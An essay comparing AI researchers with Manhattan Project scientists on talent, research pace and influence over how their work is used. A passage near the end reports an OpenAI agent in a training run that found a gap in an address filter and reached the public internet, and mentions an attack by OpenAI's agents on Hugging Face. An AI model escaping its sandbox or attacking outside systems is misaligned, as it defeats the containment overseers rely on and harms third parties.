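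A lab's success could also attract researchers, who prefer to join a company that is winning. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly because they were frustrated with Google's position in the race and partly to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Anthropic's ratio of 22 may therefore be a result of its success as much as a cause. Management also played a part, since DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold team, and 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left.

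### Startups founded by senior researchers

A new company should show more clearly what elite researchers can do without a large organisation. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several well-known colleagues and raised about $2 billion that summer. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, was also going back to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

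Seventeen months after its founding, Thinking Machines was not among the six labs with a model above 50 on the index. Elon Musk's xAI had taken only slightly longer to reach the frontier, but it had far more money for chips. Talent may not be enough without comparable compute, although Thinking Machines was also losing its founders and had chosen not to put all its resources into a general chatbot.

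Anthropic, founded by a small group from OpenAI, is the obvious counterexample, but it needed five years and tens of billions of dollars to reach the top. People also remember it because it succeeded, which is the bias Ord warned about. Discovery Loop and Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round, are too new to be evidence either way.

### Why job changes reveal little about the whole field

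These cases suggest that hiring can help a company return to the frontier and that departures may hurt it, but they are much less informative about the speed of AI as a whole. When Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI, the number of gifted researchers in the field did not change. Sixty percent of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

Moving people can still change the total a little. It may give them more compute or better colleagues, and Axios notes that constant departures interrupt projects. But the effect would be almost impossible to see. If the upheaval slowed the entire field by a tenth for six months, AI would be about 18 days behind. Release dates vary by more than that for ordinary reasons, and rapid growth in compute would help hide the loss.

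The enormous salaries don't show whether a few researchers change the pace of the whole field, either. A company can sensibly pay $200 million for a researcher who helps it make an advance two months before a competitor would have, if those two months bring in billions of dollars of business.

A better test would need a large group of top researchers to stop frontier work altogether while everyone else carried on, and nobody has run one. The wartime bomb programs came closer, because they worked mostly separately and got stuck on different problems.

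### Whether a few hundred people set the speed of AI

The best argument that small groups change the pace rests on how quickly ideas spread. In 2017 eight researchers, including Shazeer, published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. If they had found it two years later, every company might have been delayed. Companies that copy each other within months will look close together even if the ideas they copy come from very few people. A close rival limits the delay when one lab loses its team, but wouldn't if every lab lost its best people at once.

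The history of the bomb supports this argument. Very able physicists overlooked fission for four years, and Soviet physicists missed the reactor lattice for about three. German physicists never corrected their mistake about graphite. More people and money do not guarantee that someone will try the right approach.

On the other hand, several people often make the same discovery at almost the same time. Three physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein quotes Lawrence's postwar claim that Philip Abelson at Berkeley would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had kept it secret. The Transformer also built on several years of published work by other groups. Far more people are looking for improvements in AI now than in nuclear physics in the 1930s, and they can test many ideas in days. The bomb's schedule supports the elite-group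 claim less than the bomb's reputation suggests, since the first bomb used in war had the simpler design and was held up by factory production.

The disagreement is about how long an idea would have stayed undiscovered if the people who found it had been doing something else. For the bomb, the answer ranged from a week to several years. In AI, others would probably soon find any improvement that shows up in a cheap experiment, because thousands of people are running such experiments. For improvements of this kind, the few hundred people can affect one company's results without having much effect on the field.

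The wait could be much longer for ideas that look unpromising until someone spends a great deal on them. A researcher who sees the potential of such an idea still has to persuade whoever controls the chips, just as Lawrence and Oliphant had to persuade Bush. In those cases, a few executives and investors who have never trained a model may help determine the pace.

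## Scientists' influence over how their work is used

People who can speed up a technology may still have little say in how it is used. The atomic scientists helped persuade Roosevelt to start a bomb program, then spent four years trying to influence what the government did with the bomb, mostly without success. AI researchers work for companies that would struggle to replace them, so they can apply pressure in ways the physicists could not.

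### What the atomic scientists tried

When Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt in October 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also gave advice on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt didn't want that in the United States and gave nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials. Ord recounts that Bush then told the scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy, partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. Ord considers excluding them from policy a large mistake, because politicians spent little time on the subject and scientists did much of the best thinking about it. The government could have asked for written advice without promising to follow it, as it did with RAND during the Cold War.

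Niels Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it and to bring them in as partners. He hoped this would prevent an arms race. In 1944 he got a document explaining his proposal to Roosevelt and, by Ord's account, convinced him. Roosevelt sent Bohr to Churchill, who rejected the idea outright. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that ruled out telling the world about the bomb and called for steps to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, so Roosevelt may have been less convinced than he seemed.

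Ord thinks Bohr's plan had little downside in hindsight, because Soviet spies were already sending home the secrets Bohr wanted to share. Bohr didn't know that, and Stalin might have accepted the offer and built his own bombs anyway.

The most detailed objection came from Chicago. The political scientist John Mark Hansen explains in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that the main work had moved to other sites by 1943, which left the Chicago scientists time to think about policy. One of them, James Franck, had been an officer in the German unit that first used chlorine gas in the First World War, and he deeply regretted it. In June 1945 Franck and six colleagues wrote the Franck Report, which advised against a surprise attack on Japan and suggested first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. According to Martin and Halina, the group correctly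 expected an arms race and great difficulty in agreeing on international control. They also thought that using the bomb would damage America's moral authority.

That month the government asked Lawrence, Compton, Fermi and Oppenheimer whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They considered many options and reluctantly decided that none would work. The government therefore did consult scientists before Hiroshima, but the four it chose did not support the Chicago group.

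On July 17, the day after the first test explosion, Leo Szilard and 69 others on the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to consider whether using it would start an arms race. About 1 percent of the project's scientists signed. According to the Nuclear Museum, the number was low partly because Groves told workers only what they needed for their own jobs, so many didn't know they were making a bomb. Some who did know disagreed with Szilard, including Edward Teller, who argued that seeing the bomb used in war might frighten people into keeping the peace.

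Truman never saw the petition. Ord says it got no further than James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it. In other accounts, the blame falls on Groves, who held it for about a week before passing it to the War Department. Groves later fired many of the signatories, by Ord's account, and asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had ever mentioned classified information.

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lectured, and helped pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear research under a civilian agency instead of the Army. Hansen also credits them with a part in later test bans and arms-control agreements. But the act also kept nuclear research under the strict secrecy they had hoped to end. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists showed great foresight without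 "obviously creating good effects overall".

### Why almost everyone stayed

The scientists could also have quit. In *Retrospective*, Holdren writes that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only one who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Rotblat's 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project* describes his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's main purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year, Rotblat had concluded that the Germans had abandoned their project, so he no longer had a reason to stay.

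*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash disarmament movement, recounts that when Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, security officials had a thick dossier accusing him of spying. He had to keep his reasons for leaving from his colleagues, and his belongings vanished on the train journey home.

Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let someone else decide. CERN Courier similarly reports that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, although they knew Japan lacked the resources for a bomb.

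This explanation comes from one man, who wrote it four decades later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story, which apparently became public only when Rotblat told it himself.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project in December 1944 had no visible effect on its schedule. Even if the whole implosion group had left with him, probably only the plutonium bomb would have been late.

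### The race with Germany

The Allies feared a German bomb, but Germany gave up on a full-scale program in the first half of 1942, before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project and its three years of rapid work began. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* notes that the Manhattan Project's work continued at the same pace after Germany's defeat, and Klare (2025) writes that Oppenheimer and other leaders at Los Alamos chose to speed it up.

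Einstein said after the war that he would not have written to Roosevelt if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord argues that racing was still reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Germany had started early and had enough industry, although Ord thinks its relative shortage of exceptional scientists might have made a bomb impractical anyway. Otto Frisch thought the idea of a bomb was obvious enough that German scientists were probably working on it too, and they were. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wanted Britain to have a bomb mainly to threaten retaliation, even if it never intended to attack with one.

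Ord accepts that racing probably made a German bomb more likely, because signs of American work led Germany to speed up slightly. But he thinks it was reasonable to worry most about Hitler being the only leader with such a weapon.

This is a good defence of starting the program, but a much weaker one of continuing it unchanged in 1945, when the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb. By then the Soviets had also become a real competitor, partly because they had expanded their program after learning that other countries were working on a bomb.

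The Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, recalls that American intelligence estimated in 1961 that the Soviets had four.

AI companies know more about their competitors than the Allies knew about Germany, because anyone can test a released model. The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is clearly real. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, and about whether China's government intends to race for the most advanced AI or mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy. A wrong guess about either could heavily influence American policy.

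Even correct information doesn't settle what to do. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". A large lead could just as well be a reason to slow down.

### How AI researchers put pressure on their employers

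In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was reinstated within five days. The scientists at Los Alamos could not make a similar threat because they had no other bomb program to join. But OpenAI's employees used their power to overrule the board that was supposed to keep the company to its mission, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

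The largest recent protest was milder. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. They argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later 1,171, or about 6 percent of the 20,900 researchers and engineers whom Zeki Data counted at ten AI companies, although some signatories may not be researchers or engineers.

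Szilard's petition had to pass through officials who disagreed with it. By contrast, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both their companies endorsed it. The statement was easy to endorse partly because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, but there is no good evidence that the statement influenced them.

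Protests over military use have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

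### Leaving for a rival, and owning shares

Researchers who resign over safety often go to a competitor. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Leike may do more good there, and his public criticism embarrassed OpenAI. But he stayed in the field, and his move may have helped a close competitor develop AI faster.

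When a company refuses a customer, the customer can turn to another supplier. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, the government moved much of the work to other companies' models. A refusal affects what the government can do only if every capable supplier also refuses. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to the pace of AI in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that slowing the race requires coordination.

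I think this objection shows that resigning doesn't slow AI down, but another reason to resign is that former employees have less to lose than current ones when they tell the public and lawmakers what the company is doing. The atomic scientists had most of their influence this way, after they had left the project or the war had ended.

Scientists who leave a lab can risk losing their shares if they want to remain free to criticise it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that people had already earned, and it released former employees from their agreements not to criticise it.

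People who still work at a lab have a simpler conflict of interest, since their shares are worth more if it stays ahead. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) describes meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. Asked why they worked there, the person said that in the meantime they got "a nice house and car". This is only one conversation, and other researchers sincerely believe that a careful company should be at the frontier. Money also doesn't fully explain why people stay, since nearly all the Los Alamos scientists stayed with no financial stake in the bomb.

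### OpenAI's pause and its fired researchers

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got onto the public internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report on the incident. OpenAI had justified the run by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and, about five days later, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

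Condon counts the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months. The first followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The September pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart. The wider pause lasted only about six days, and Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the time, so the pause probably barely delayed the field as a whole. OpenAI would have lost its position if it had paused for several months. A company facing competition can therefore stop long enough to fix a fault, but stopping long enough to solve a hard research problem would do it serious commercial harm.

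Manhattan Project scientists had a comparable scare in 1942. Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told Compton, who said later that accepting Nazi rule would be better than running such a risk. New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen. Ord praises them for checking, but points out that secrecy prevented outside review and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work. Los Alamos scientists got an easier question badly wrong in 1954, when a hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as they had calculated.

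Outsiders can examine AI companies more closely than they could examine Los Alamos. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in August. But the employees who deal with outside evaluators still depend on the company for their jobs.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies, and believed OpenAI had fired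 all three for putting safety ahead of its interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has to protect some information even from well-meaning staff, but it can also use a rule against sharing information as an excuse to remove a critic. The researchers said that OpenAI's messages about the firings had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had promised to admit monitors before the firings took place, so the researchers' letter may have made little difference.

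### Sole authority over weapons and models

Truman ordered on August 10, 1945, that nobody drop a third atomic bomb without his express permission. American presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons ever since. Gibbons compares this with the power of the heads of AI companies to release a model. Each can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people, for example if criminals use the model to attack power grids or develop biological weapons, though nuclear weapons can kill that many in half an hour.

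Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, some members of Congress want to limit it, and several other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

The comparison fits some releases better than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to do so in June 2026. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so releasing one is closer to launching a weapon. A chief executive also faces more resistance than a president does, from a board, investors, regulators and staff. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman suggests that some of these checks are weaker than they look.

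Some people worry more about companies having too much power over governments. The venture capital firm a16z imagines a private company called McBombalds that builds the atomic bomb. Its board dislikes the plan to bomb Japanese cities, so the company offers the US government only conditional access to the weapon. Because a16z invests in AI companies, it has a financial interest in the argument, but the problem is real. Franck and Szilard wanted to advise an elected government, whereas a company that refuses to supply one is using a veto that voters never gave it. The company may still be right to refuse, just as a scientist may be right to resign.

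### When the employer is a company

Most researchers at AI companies have little say in how others use their work, as Martin and Halina expected. Executives decide what to release, and governments decide how their own agencies use it. Researchers can still advise on safety, which is closer to what Ord recommends than Bush's ban on policy advice was.

Large spending can also make a project hard to stop, whoever owns it. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb, since the money had already been spent. An AI company has a better excuse for releasing its product, because it still has bills to pay, and the pressure to release is at least as strong.

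The advice to find out whether a race is real applies to companies too, and to individual researchers. Many say they work at a frontier lab because a less careful one would otherwise get ahead. The physicists had a similar reason for building the bomb, and most kept working after that reason no longer applied. Researchers who decide in advance what evidence would change their minds are more likely to notice it.

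AI researchers also have more opportunities to influence decisions. When the Chicago scientists wrote their report, the first bombs were weeks from completion, and the war ended days after the government used them. A leading AI lab may release a new model every month or two, so researchers who lose an argument about one release can soon argue about the next, with evidence of what the previous model did.
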